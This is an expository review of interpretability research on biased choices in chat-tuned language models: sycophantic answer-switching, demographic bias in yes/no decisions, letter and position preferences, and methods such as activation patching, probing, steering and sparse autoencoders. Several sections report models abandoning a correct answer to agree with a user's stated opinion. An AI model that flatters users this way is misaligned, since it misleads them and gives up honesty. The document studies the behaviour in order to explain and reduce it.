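# Mechanistic explanations of biased choices in instruction-tuned language models

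## Biased choices and the parts of a language model

Instruction-tuned language models, the kind behind chat assistants, often have to choose from a short list of answers, for example when they take a multiple-choice test, approve or reject a loan, or pick one of two job candidates. Their choices can shift with things that should make no difference, such as the letter in front of an option, a number earlier in the prompt, or the race that a candidate's name suggests. Researchers who study the mechanisms of biased choices look for the parts of the network that produce these shifts. Most of this research dates from 2025 and 2026, and most of it uses models whose weights anyone can download, because researchers have to read and alter a model's internal activity.

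*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) illustrates one such shift with a multiple-choice science question. The model correctly answers (D), helium. The researchers then add one sentence from the user, "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model answers (B), hydrogen. The added sentence contains no argument or new fact. Researchers call this behaviour sycophantic agreement.

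### Two standards for calling a choice biased

A choice is biased if it changes with a feature of the prompt that, by a stated standard, should not affect it. Researchers use two standards.

When a question has a known correct answer, that answer is the standard. Helium stays right whatever the user believes, so a model that picks helium on its own but switches to hydrogen when the user favors it has made an error. A model can also pick the right letter by luck or memory, so Chen and colleagues keep a question only if the model picks the right letter unaided and still picks the right answer when they swap the letters or the texts of the options. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, use 1,000 questions that every model in their study answers correctly at first. They then challenge the answer in 11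 ways, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", and count how often the model changes its answer.

Checking the model's answer without the user's opinion separates bias from plain error. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a "systematic departure from a [genuine] norm or standard of correctness" (quoted in Johnson 2024, *Varieties of Bias*). This definition is too broad, according to a review of Kelly's *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A basketball referee who misapplies one rule in the same way against both teams departs from the rules systematically but favours neither team. Similarly, a model that wrongly answers hydrogen with or without the user's opinion is making an error that the opinion did not cause.

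Hiring has no answer key. Whether an employer should interview a particular applicant is a matter of judgement, so researchers compare the model's choices with one another instead. They change an attribute that should be irrelevant, hold everything else fixed, and require the choice to stay put. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, write the two prompts as x = T(C, a) and x′ = T(C, a′). T is a template, C is the task and its context, and a and a′ are two values of the attribute, for example two races. For a yes-or-no decision the requirement comes to

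P(Yes | x) ≈ P(Yes | x′).

*Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) fills identical texts with different demographic details, asks for a bare "Yes" or "No" (in Dutch, "Ja" or "Nee"), and compares the resulting probabilities. In a test run with 200 sampled instances, the probability of "Yes" had a standard deviation of about 0.000004, so random variation between runs would not explain a gap large enough to matter in practice.

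This invariance standard rests on the old rule of treating like cases alike, which Kelly calls symmetry. A model that rejects every applicant satisfies this rule. The rule also leaves open which cases are alike. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that the US military draft applies only to men, so a correct answer about it has to depend on sex. They built 16,000 questions about cases where differences between groups may matter, some based on facts and some on values, and found that existing methods for reducing bias can backfire on these questions.

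Demir and colleagues therefore label each of their roughly 2,500 prompt pairs as "invariant", "dependent" or "agnostic". The model should give the same response to both prompts in an invariant pair and use the demographic information in a dependent pair, while either approach is acceptable for an agnostic pair. They developed the labelling policy with domain experts but concede that it "encodes contestable normative claims", so they plan to release the pairs without the scoring rubrics.

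So both standards are normative and come from outside the model. A network's weights don't mark helium as correct or race as irrelevant. Johnson defends an account of bias that doesn't depend on a norm. On this account, a bias is an assumption that narrows many possible conclusions down to one and is not itself evidence. For example, human vision relies on the assumption that light comes from above, which is usually true but occasionally produces an illusion. This account separates the question of whether a model has a bias from whether that bias is bad. That suits research on mechanisms, because the same components may carry a user's opinion towards the answer whether the user is right or wrong.

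A user's stated opinion is weak evidence, so some movement towards (B) may be reasonable. It is harder to defend dropping a correct answer because a user with no stated expertise names another letter.

### How the network produces a choice

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what follows as a series of additions. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models that Chen and colleagues study, has 32). Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block, also called a feedforward block. Each block reads the vector at a token position, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

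x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The running vector at each position is the residual stream.

Attention blocks move information between positions. Each one consists of several attention heads working side by side, and each head has two separable parts. The query-key part compares the current position with itself and every earlier one and produces a set of weights, which fix where the head looks. The output-value part fixes what the head copies from there. For position i, the head's output is

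Σ a_ij · x_j · W_OV, summed over all positions j up to i,

where a_ij is the weight on position j and W_OV is the matrix that transforms the copied vector. Take the last token of the helium prompt. A head there could put most of its weight on the "(B)" in the user's sentence and copy the identity of that letter forward. It could also put the same weight on "(B)" and copy something of no consequence, which is why a picture of where a head looks proves little about its effect.

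MLP blocks work on one position at a time. Ferrando and colleagues describe them as a kind of memory. Each neuron in a block responds to a pattern in the incoming vector and adds its own vector to the stream in proportion to that response.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector at the last position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. To determine the model's choice, researchers compare only the scores for the permitted answers, either "A" to "D" or "Yes" and "No". Chen and colleagues end each prompt with the beginning of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token will be a letter.

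The usual measure is the logit difference, the score of one answer minus the score of another. If helium's letter scores 2 higher than its rival, the model gives it e², or about 7.4, times the rival's probability. At a difference of 0, the two are equally likely. The logit difference can show a push towards (B) even when the push is too small to change the answer.

Because every component adds to the same stream, the final logits are the sum of contributions from each head, each MLP block and the original token vector. The difference between the logits of (B) and (D) can be split up the same way, so in principle a researcher can list how much each component directly contributed to it. Models rescale the stream before using it, so the sum is exact only if one holds that scale fixed. The list also omits indirect effects. For example, an early head may add almost nothing directly to the score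 of (B) but still change what later heads read from the stream.

Measuring only the letter a model chooses can also miss bias in its free-form answers. Demir and colleagues trained one model to give matching next-token probabilities under both versions of a prompt. It did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, but its free-form answers still differed between groups far more than answers produced with their best method.

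### From base model to assistant

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model, answers in two sentences and stops. Post-training causes this difference and commonly has three stages.

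- **Supervised fine-tuning** continues next-token training on example conversations. Developers usually exclude the prompts from the training objective, so the model learns to produce the replies and not the questions.
- **Preference optimisation** uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. In the classic version, developers fit a reward model to the pairs, so that the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r is the reward score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the language model's responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves, making chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones.
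- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** scores answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

Any of these stages can create or strengthen a bias, even if the training data contains no example of it. Blank and colleagues measured sycophantic agreement at each stage of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with a public training pipeline. The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO, and it stayed near 32% through the final stage. Yet they found only 11 preference pairs, out of about 260,000, in which a user corrected a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in to the user.

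The source of the responses mattered more. In about half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model is 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%. In the official versions of Tülu 3 8B, whose preference data came from a wider pool of models, DPO slightly lowered the rate, which is evidence against DPO itself being the cause.

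Reinforcement learning can similarly worsen demographic bias as a side effect. Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model on 10,000 conversations that mention no people, then trained it against a standard reward model. The model's answers became more helpful, but the gaps between demographic groups widened. Part of the cause was the reward model, which scored the same response higher when the prompt described a white or male person. The training algorithm ranks responses only against others to the same prompt, so it never compared responses to prompts that described different people.

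All of these stages present text in a fixed layout, the chat template. Special tokens mark each message with a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. The prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Model families use quite different markers for the same role. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents these markers token by token because its experiment keeps a passage the same and changes only the role around it.

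In a study of bias, the template labels a user's opinion as coming from the user. The template also complicates comparisons with base models. Lambert describes a small base model that rambles and produces malformed role markers when given prompts in this format. If a base model and its tuned version respond differently to a cue, the base model's unfamiliarity with the template may account for part of the difference.

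### What makes an explanation mechanistic

One answer to why the model chose hydrogen is that it tends to switch to whichever option the user names. This behavioural regularity predicts the next case fairly well but leaves open how the switch happens. Another answer is that, after many matrix multiplications, the logit for "B" was higher than the logit for "D". The same is true of every "B" the model has produced, so it doesn't explain this one. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for mistaking a restatement of what the network does for an explanation.

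A mechanistic explanation, as they define it, identifies the parts of a system, what each part does, and how the parts are organised to produce the phenomenon together. The helium question has at least two candidate explanations. The model might retrieve helium as usual, but a separate signal from the user's opinion might outweigh it near the end. Or the opinion might redirect the retrieval itself, so that helium never reaches the last position. Both would produce the same answers but require different repairs.

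Observation alone will not show which is right. Millière and Buckner adopt the interventionist test of causation, which says that X directly causes Y if some change to X would change Y while everything else is held fixed. Patching and steering make such changes inside a network, whereas probing shows only that information is present.

Very different mechanisms can produce the same biased behaviour, as an example from Johnson shows. Three evaluators reject Mary's application to study mathematics. The first believes that women are worse at abstract thought. The second professes a belief in equality but finds Mary less suitable, without giving reasons. The third is a program that compares applicants with people who succeeded in the past, most of them men. All three make the same decision, with the same pattern linking it to Mary's sex, but changing the first evaluator's beliefs would not change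 how the program decides.

Behavioural work is still needed on this account. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) stress that it establishes what needs explaining, and that unexpected failures help narrow down the possible mechanisms. They also doubt that a network has one true set of parts. Researchers can divide it into layers, heads, neurons or directions in the residual stream, and the best division depends on the purpose. Layers are enough for finding roughly when the opinion begins to influence the model, but removing that influence without affecting the model's knowledge of chemistry will probably require a finer division.

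One can also ask the model to explain its choice. Its answer might be that hydrogen is the most abundant element in stars, with no mention of the user. This explanation is more text from the same network, and it may not identify what caused the choice. Written reasoning can similarly omit the influence of a candidate's race. People also miss many of their own biases when they introspect. Johnson notes that vision scientists learned through experiments, not introspection, that human vision assumes light comes from above.

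## What each stage of an explanation must show

To explain a biased choice, researchers usually measure the bias first, then look for components that seem to carry it, alter those components, and work out what the signal inside them represents. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next.

### Measuring the bias

Researchers start with matched prompt pairs, which are meant to differ only in the feature suspected of causing the bias. In *BiasCause*, Xie, Yin and colleagues (2025) ask models to recommend a job for a named person, and 50 of their pairs use names that share a root, such as Stephen and Stephanie. The names in each of these pairs differ in gender but not in origin. However, one name may be more common than the other, and this could also cause a gap in the recommendations.

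The choice of prompt pair also limits what the later stages can show. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching picks out only the components that deal with the difference between two prompts. For the helium question, comparing "I believe the answer is (B)" with a prompt that has no opinion will pick up everything that responds to an opinion, including parts that only register that the user has one. If the comparison prompt instead reads "I believe the answer is (D)", only the parts that track the user's letter will show up. The (B) and (D) prompts also have the same length, which makes it easier to copy activations between them.

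The model must also answer correctly when the prompt leaves out the user's opinion. Shuffling the answer options separates the effect of that opinion from a general preference for the letter B.

The choice of measure also needs checking, because it can change which part of a network looks important. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL while it recalled facts. Their ratio for the weight of the subject's last token was 4.33 with probabilities and 1.22 with logit differences. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add to logits directly. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A study of choices should also count the answers that change.

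All this supports a modest claim, that the choice depends on the feature for prompts like the ones tested.

### Locating components

A probe is a small, usually linear classifier trained to predict some property of the prompt from the activations at one layer. If a probe can tell from layer 15 which letter the user named, that information is present at layer 15. The model might not use it, as Naseem (2026) notes in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, because a probe can read directions of the residual stream that later components don't. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite a pretrained model in which moral framing is easy to decode but has no measurable effect on the model's moral verdict. The direction that carries the framing is nearly at right angles to the one that sets the verdict.

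The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the network, as if the model stopped there. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works because the stream is a running sum. On the helium question, the lens might show (D) ahead until layer 20 and (B) ahead from then on. That would show where the switch happens but not what causes it. Early layers may also store information in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot decode, so a variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer.

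Activation patching goes further by changing the computation. Researchers run the model on the prompt without the cue and save its activations. Then they run it on the prompt with the cue, overwrite one component's activation with the saved one, and see how far the logit difference moves. They repeat this for every component of interest. A common score is

recovery = (patched − biased) / (unbiased − biased),

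where each term is a logit difference, here the score of (D) minus the score of (B). A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the unbiased score in full. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of how models solve logic problems, rescales its logit differences in a similar way and averages over the prompts first. Without averaging, one pair with almost no gap between its two runs could produce an enormous ratio.

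Suppose the logit difference is 2.0 without the cue and −1.0 with it, so the cue has flipped the answer. Patching five heads brings it back to 1.4. The recovery is

(1.4 − (−1.0)) / (2.0 − (−1.0)) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8.

A value of 0.8 is hard to judge by itself. If patching five random heads gives 0.05, which leaves the logit difference at −0.85, the chosen heads clearly matter more than a random set of the same size.

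A patch can also raise the recovery score by damaging the computation. If the damage gave every letter the same logit, the logit difference would be 0 and the recovery 0.33. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and recommend checking each answer's logit separately. A repair should raise the logit of (D), whereas damage may lower the logit of (B) without raising that of (D).

Patching every component takes a long time. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, and each needs its own run for every prompt pair. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

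effect ≈ (a_unbiased − a_biased) · g.

Here a is a component's activation and g is the gradient, which gives the change in the logit difference for a tiny change in that activation. One backward pass computes g for every component. The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activation, so it can be badly off for large changes. Researchers can use it to shortlist components and then patch those in full.

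A component can have high recovery even if the bias doesn't arise there. Suppose a late head writes out whichever letter the earlier layers have selected. In the run without the cue, it writes (D). Copying its output into the biased run restores (D), even though the head does nothing with the user's opinion. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that an activation copied from a late layer carries the effects of all the earlier components that fed into it. The extreme case is the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that replacing this whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt, so its recovery is 1 for any bias.

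To tell such a head from one that carries the bias, researchers can test whether the head matters just as much when the model chooses the same letter without a cue, or they can swap the letters on the options. They can also use path patching, which lets a patched component affect only one chosen later component. If a middle-layer head picks up the signal from the user's sentence and passes it to the late head, path patching can show both steps.

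### Changing components

Causal tests can show whether a set of components is necessary for the bias and whether it is sufficient to produce it. To test necessity, researchers put the components' activations from the unbiased run into the biased run. If the bias disappears, it depended on the activations that were replaced. To test sufficiency, they put biased activations into the unbiased run, and the model may then choose (B) although the prompt contains no opinion. Some papers treat the correct answer as the behaviour to explain, so they swap the two terms.

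The necessity and sufficiency tests can disagree, which Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with logic gates. Suppose two heads carry the user's letter and either one is enough to flip the answer. Removing one changes nothing, so the necessity test misses both heads, but the sufficiency test finds each of them. If the flip requires both heads, removing either one prevents it, but adding only one to the unbiased run does nothing, so the sufficiency test misses both. A study that patches in only one direction can therefore miss part or all of the mechanism.

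Redundancy of this kind occurs in real models. GPT-2 completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", using heads that copy the name. When researchers disable one of these heads, others that are normally inactive start copying the name instead, which is called self-repair. One study cited by Heimersheim and Nanda found that the backup heads replaced about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 1.0 to the logit difference would lower it by only about 0.3. A small effect from removing one component is therefore poor evidence that its role is minor, and it helps to patch all the suspected components together.

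Ablation removes a component's output without taking a replacement from a matched prompt. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, classifies zero ablation as out-of-distribution by construction. Zero ablation gives the rest of the network an input unlike any it normally gets, so the model's choice may change because of the disruption. Mean ablation reduces this problem, but Heimersheim and Nanda recommend matched-prompt patching over both in most situations.

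Steering adds a vector to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the direction and α sets the strength and sign. If a positive α makes the model agree with the user more often and a negative α makes it agree less, v gives some control over the behaviour. The model need not use v in its ordinary computation, though. A large enough push in almost any direction will change some answers, so the natural comparison is a random vector of the same length.

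Researchers also need to test an intervention on items that they didn't use to choose the components or fit the vector. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to edits to a model's knowledge that failed when the prompt was paraphrased, and to ablations that suppressed a behaviour on the test set but did not do so reliably on different data. Researchers need to check for side effects as well. An intervention could end sycophantic agreement by making the model ignore everything the user writes. The model would then score very well on resisting wrong opinions but could no longer use a correct hint or follow an instruction.

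### Identifying concepts

Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal signal, from its content, which is what the signal stands for. Suppose an experiment finds an attention head that lowers some job candidates' scores. The head's signal might stand for race, foreign birth or the rarity of a name, and removing the head could have the same effect in all three cases. Concept-level analysis is an attempt to distinguish these cases.

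One way to find a concept direction is to subtract averages:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it).

Any other average difference between the two sets of prompts also ends up in v, so the prompts must match closely. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, used this method to study how models judge jealousy. The concepts they studied included the other person's superiority and the relevance of the contest to the loser's self-image. For each concept, they had Gemini-3-Pro write 200 pairs of short scenarios. The two scenarios in a pair had to have the same setting, relationship and sentence structure.

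Directions for related concepts often overlap, and Shou and Guan removed the overlap by projection. For one unwanted direction u of length 1, the formula is

v′ = v − (v · u)u.

This leaves v′ with no component along u, but if the model uses one shared signal for both concepts, the projection also removes part of that signal.

They also included a placebo concept that should have no effect, whether the events happened on a Tuesday or a Thursday. This guards against a method that would find an effect for any concept. The control is easy to pass, however, because a weekday has so little to do with jealousy. A direction that represents unpleasantness in general might also pass and be mislabelled "superiority". Finally, they added and subtracted the directions in eight models from three families to see whether the judgements of jealousy rose and fell.

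A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. Models seem to store more features than they have neurons, by using overlapping directions, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Zhang and colleagues describe the autoencoder as a way of unpacking this overlap. It is a separate small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

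activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f is that feature's strength. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the features' total strength, which keeps most features at zero. A person or another language model then labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

A feature's label is a hypothesis about what activates the feature. It should predict whether new texts will activate it, including texts that express the concept in different words and near misses that don't express it. Joshi and colleagues note that automatic labels can score well even on random structure, so good predictions are not enough. Changing the feature should also move the choice in the direction the label implies. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list other known failures, including duplicate features and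 features that change with the random seed used in training. A researcher's settings also affect whether one broad feature splits into several narrow ones.

None of these methods can separate two concepts that always occur together in the data. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together, so that no analysis of those texts can assign a signal to sentiment alone. A study of hiring has the same problem if every name that suggests a particular race also suggests poverty, so it needs some prompts that suggest one without the other.

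### From input to choice

A full explanation joins the findings into a chain. For the helium question, the chain might start with middle-layer heads that copy the user's letter to the last position, and continue with a later MLP block that turns that signal into a higher score for (B) than for helium. Path patching can test each link. To test the whole chain, researchers can replace everything outside it and see whether the bias remains. *A Implies B* runs a similar test on logic problems. It holds attention heads fixed, releases only those in the proposed circuit, and checks that the logit difference comes close to its full value on the altered prompt.

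The chain should also predict results in cases that weren't used to find it. If the user names (A) instead, the same heads should carry (A). Blocking those heads should make the model choose helium again, because the signal for helium was present throughout. If the opinion had instead redirected the retrieval of helium, subtracting the push towards (B) at the end would not restore the right answer. Barez and colleagues describe a wider call in the field for claims that others can reproduce and, in principle, refute.

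### Claims that exceed the evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence by the three levels of Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Evidence from one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. The first level is association, or whether two things occur together, which a probe can show. The second is intervention, or what happens on average when someone changes one of them, which patching and steering can show. The third is counterfactual and concerns a particular case, such as whether the model would have answered helium to this prompt if that head had behaved differently.

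Joshi and colleagues applied the ladder to 186 claims from 50 papers, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the main annotator. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% used wording that suggested a higher level than the method could support. Typically, a paper had patched some components and called them "the circuit", which implies that there is no other. Excusing certain conventional phrases lowers the share to 47%. Hedges such as "may encode" didn't lower a claim's level, and fact-checking against the original papers covered only 43 claims. The audit therefore measures wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

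The counterfactual level is easier to reach in a neural network than in medicine, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. The difficulty is deciding what to hold fixed, since the experiment measures a different effect when backup heads can respond to the change than when they are frozen.

Joshi and colleagues attribute to Neel Nanda and others the pragmatic objection that interpretability should be judged by success on well-chosen practical tasks. They reply that success on one task carries over to another only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first but fail on the second. For example, probes built on sparse autoencoder features have failed when the data changed. Both views have some merit. Steering that reduces sycophancy on varied new questions is useful whatever its mechanism, but it doesn't explain why the model was sycophantic.

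### Several circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every sub-network, and they found 85 that did the task perfectly on their own. Each of these could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. They also took two candidate algorithms, searched for neurons that matched them under intervention, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000.

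These networks are far simpler than language models. Training them on more tasks at once reduced the number of valid explanations, up to about four tasks, so a model that does many things may have fewer competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept the difference in scale but argue that someone has to show why the problem would disappear in larger models. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers.

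Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true set of parts. They compare it to an organism, which biologists describe in terms of organs, cells and molecules without contradiction. This comparison shows how a description by layers and a description by heads can both be true, but it does not cover the explanations that Méloux and colleagues deliberately counted, which are of the same kind and disagree about the algorithm or its location. Further evidence can sometimes decide between these explanations. The task Méloux and colleagues used has only four combinations of inputs, but a researcher studying sycophancy can always write another prompt, such as one that puts the user's opinion before the question.

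### When patching part of a state misleads

Concepts rarely line up with whole components, so researchers often patch only one direction within an activation. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

b + ((a − b) · v)v,

where a comes from the source run and b is the activation being overwritten. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can produce the right answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

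Their example is a network with three hidden neurons. An input x gives the hidden state (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first neuron, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output therefore equals x and normally depends only on the third neuron. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along an equal mix of the first two neurons changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for x = 5, so the patch looks completely successful, even though it leaves the third neuron unchanged. The patch uses the difference in the first neuron, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which does affect the output but is normally zero.

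Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern when GPT-2 completed the sentence about John and Mary. Patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer slightly increased it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see only a fact about how representations are arranged. They show that the proposed test, which keeps only the part of a direction that can affect the output, also rejects good directions. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron alone is the right direction, yet the test cuts its patched output from 5 to 1.8. They also argue that the search for MLP directions failed to find anything, since the suspect directions produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original task right.

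Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the effect of patching a learned direction with that of replacing the whole state at the same place. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one learned direction just before the output moved the answer 2.98 times as far as replacing the whole state. This can happen because replacing the rest of the state partly cancels the effect. Across their experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so it came largely from the method. They recommend reporting the whole-state effect next to any learned-direction effect, and not treating a larger effect as stronger evidence.

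This comparison would not catch the misleading direction in the three-neuron example, because that direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. Makelov and colleagues did accept one direction in GPT-2's residual stream as faithful to the model's computation, based on both its effect on the answer and further experiments on its role in a circuit that earlier researchers had mapped.

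## Preferring an option for its letter or position

Language models often answer a multiple-choice question differently when the same options appear in a different order. If the correct answer, helium, moves from (D) to (A), a model that picked it may now pick something else. A preference for certain letters or positions also complicates the study of other biases, because many experiments read the model's choice from a letter.

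### How much the order matters

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested models on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They put the right answer under (A) in every question, then repeated the test for (B), (C) and (D). The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's accuracy at its best and worst letters. In the five-shot condition, the prompt begins with five solved examples.

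| Model | Direct answer | Five-shot | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Larger models tend to have smaller gaps, but Qwen3-235B has a larger one than Qwen3-32B. Solved examples made some models much worse, perhaps because the examples' right answers fall unevenly across the letters. Written reasoning shrank most of the gaps in English, but in Chinese GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with reasoning.

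Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separate how often the order changes an answer from where the changed answers land. They tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks and rotated the options, so that each option appeared once under every letter. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes at least once. If the choice never changes, it falls once on each letter, so only the questions that flip can make the totals uneven. This gives an exact formula:

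unevenness = flip rate × skew.

Unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, and skew is the same measure computed only on the questions where the model flips. Suppose two models both answer (A) 40% of the time and spread the rest evenly. One might flip on 20% of the questions and always answer (A) on those. The other might flip on 80% and answer (A) on about 44% of those. Both models have the same unevenness, but the first has a higher skew because its preference for (A) is stronger, though it affects fewer questions.

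Less accurate models flip their answers more often (the rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate is −0.95), and within a model the flips cluster on questions where its top two options are nearly tied. The flipped answers lean towards letters that the model also favours on a separate set of questions. This suggests that a letter preference determines the model's answer when it is unsure, although Ok and colleagues did not look inside the models and make no causal claim.

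Corrections to the output affect the two factors differently. On questions with at least three options, the average gap between the best and worst letters was 16.7 points. Dividing each letter's probability by the model's general preference for it cut the gap to 9.6 points but left the flip rate unchanged. Combining the probabilities from one order and its reverse cut the gap to 8.2 points and removed about a third of the flips. But accuracy rose by only 2.8 points, and the share of questions on which the model stuck to one wrong option rose by 6.2 points. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) includes a more extreme correction, which hides the options while the model answers and then uses a semantic matcher to match its text to an option. This eliminates flips by construction but sharply lowers accuracy.

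### Letter or position

In an ordinary prompt, (A) always comes first, so a model that prefers (A) could be favoring the token "A" or the first position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoid (D), and noted that moving the correct answer between options cannot separate these two explanations.

Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had models write multiple-choice questions with and without letters on the options. With letters, Llama models usually put the right answer under (A), Qwen3 and DeepSeek models under (B), and Gemini models under (B) or (C). Nearly all underused (D). Without letters, the right answers shifted towards first place across the models. The models can therefore favour first place without the letter "A", and the letters seem to have weakened that preference.

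When a model writes a multiple-choice question instead of answering one, it decides where the right answer goes. Tang and colleagues could predict that position better than chance from the model's activations on the question's text, before it had written any options. Steering Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at layer 13 moved the right answer from (A) to (B) in about 22% of cases and left most answers where they were, so the signal has some influence on the position.

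### How a model turns content into a letter

To answer with a letter, a model has to work out which option is right and then find the letter attached to it, a step researchers call symbol binding. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that symbol binding is a separate skill in Chinchilla, a family of base models from DeepMind. On MMLU, where chance is 25%, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to name the letter and 32% when the researchers scored the text of the options instead. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% by letter and 65% by text.

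They then looked for the components of the larger model that directly raise the right letter's logit. They found 45, of which 32 were attention heads and 13 were MLP blocks. Patching all 45 together from a prompt with a different right letter recovered most of the model's performance on that prompt. With some earlier heads included, the main route is as follows:

1. At the last position of the prompt, content-gatherer heads attend to the text of the right option and copy information about it there. The clearest example is head 18 in layer 24.
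2. Correct-letter heads use this information to attend to the matching letter. Head 62 in layer 40 has the largest direct effect.
3. The correct-letter heads copy that letter forward, which raises its logit. Later heads probably amplify the result.

The matching in step 2 cannot rely on a letter's token to hold information about the option's text, because the letter comes first and a token can only receive information from earlier tokens. The "C" in "(C) helium", for example, cannot carry the information that helium follows. Lieberum and colleagues proposed that the heads match by place in the list, so that the last position and the "C" would both hold something like "third item". They compressed the signals used for this matching to three dimensions without hurting the heads' performance.

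This explanation worked less well when the labels changed. With random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the compressed signals recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly and the heads contributed almost nothing. The signal therefore partly encodes list order in general and is partly specific to the letters A to D.

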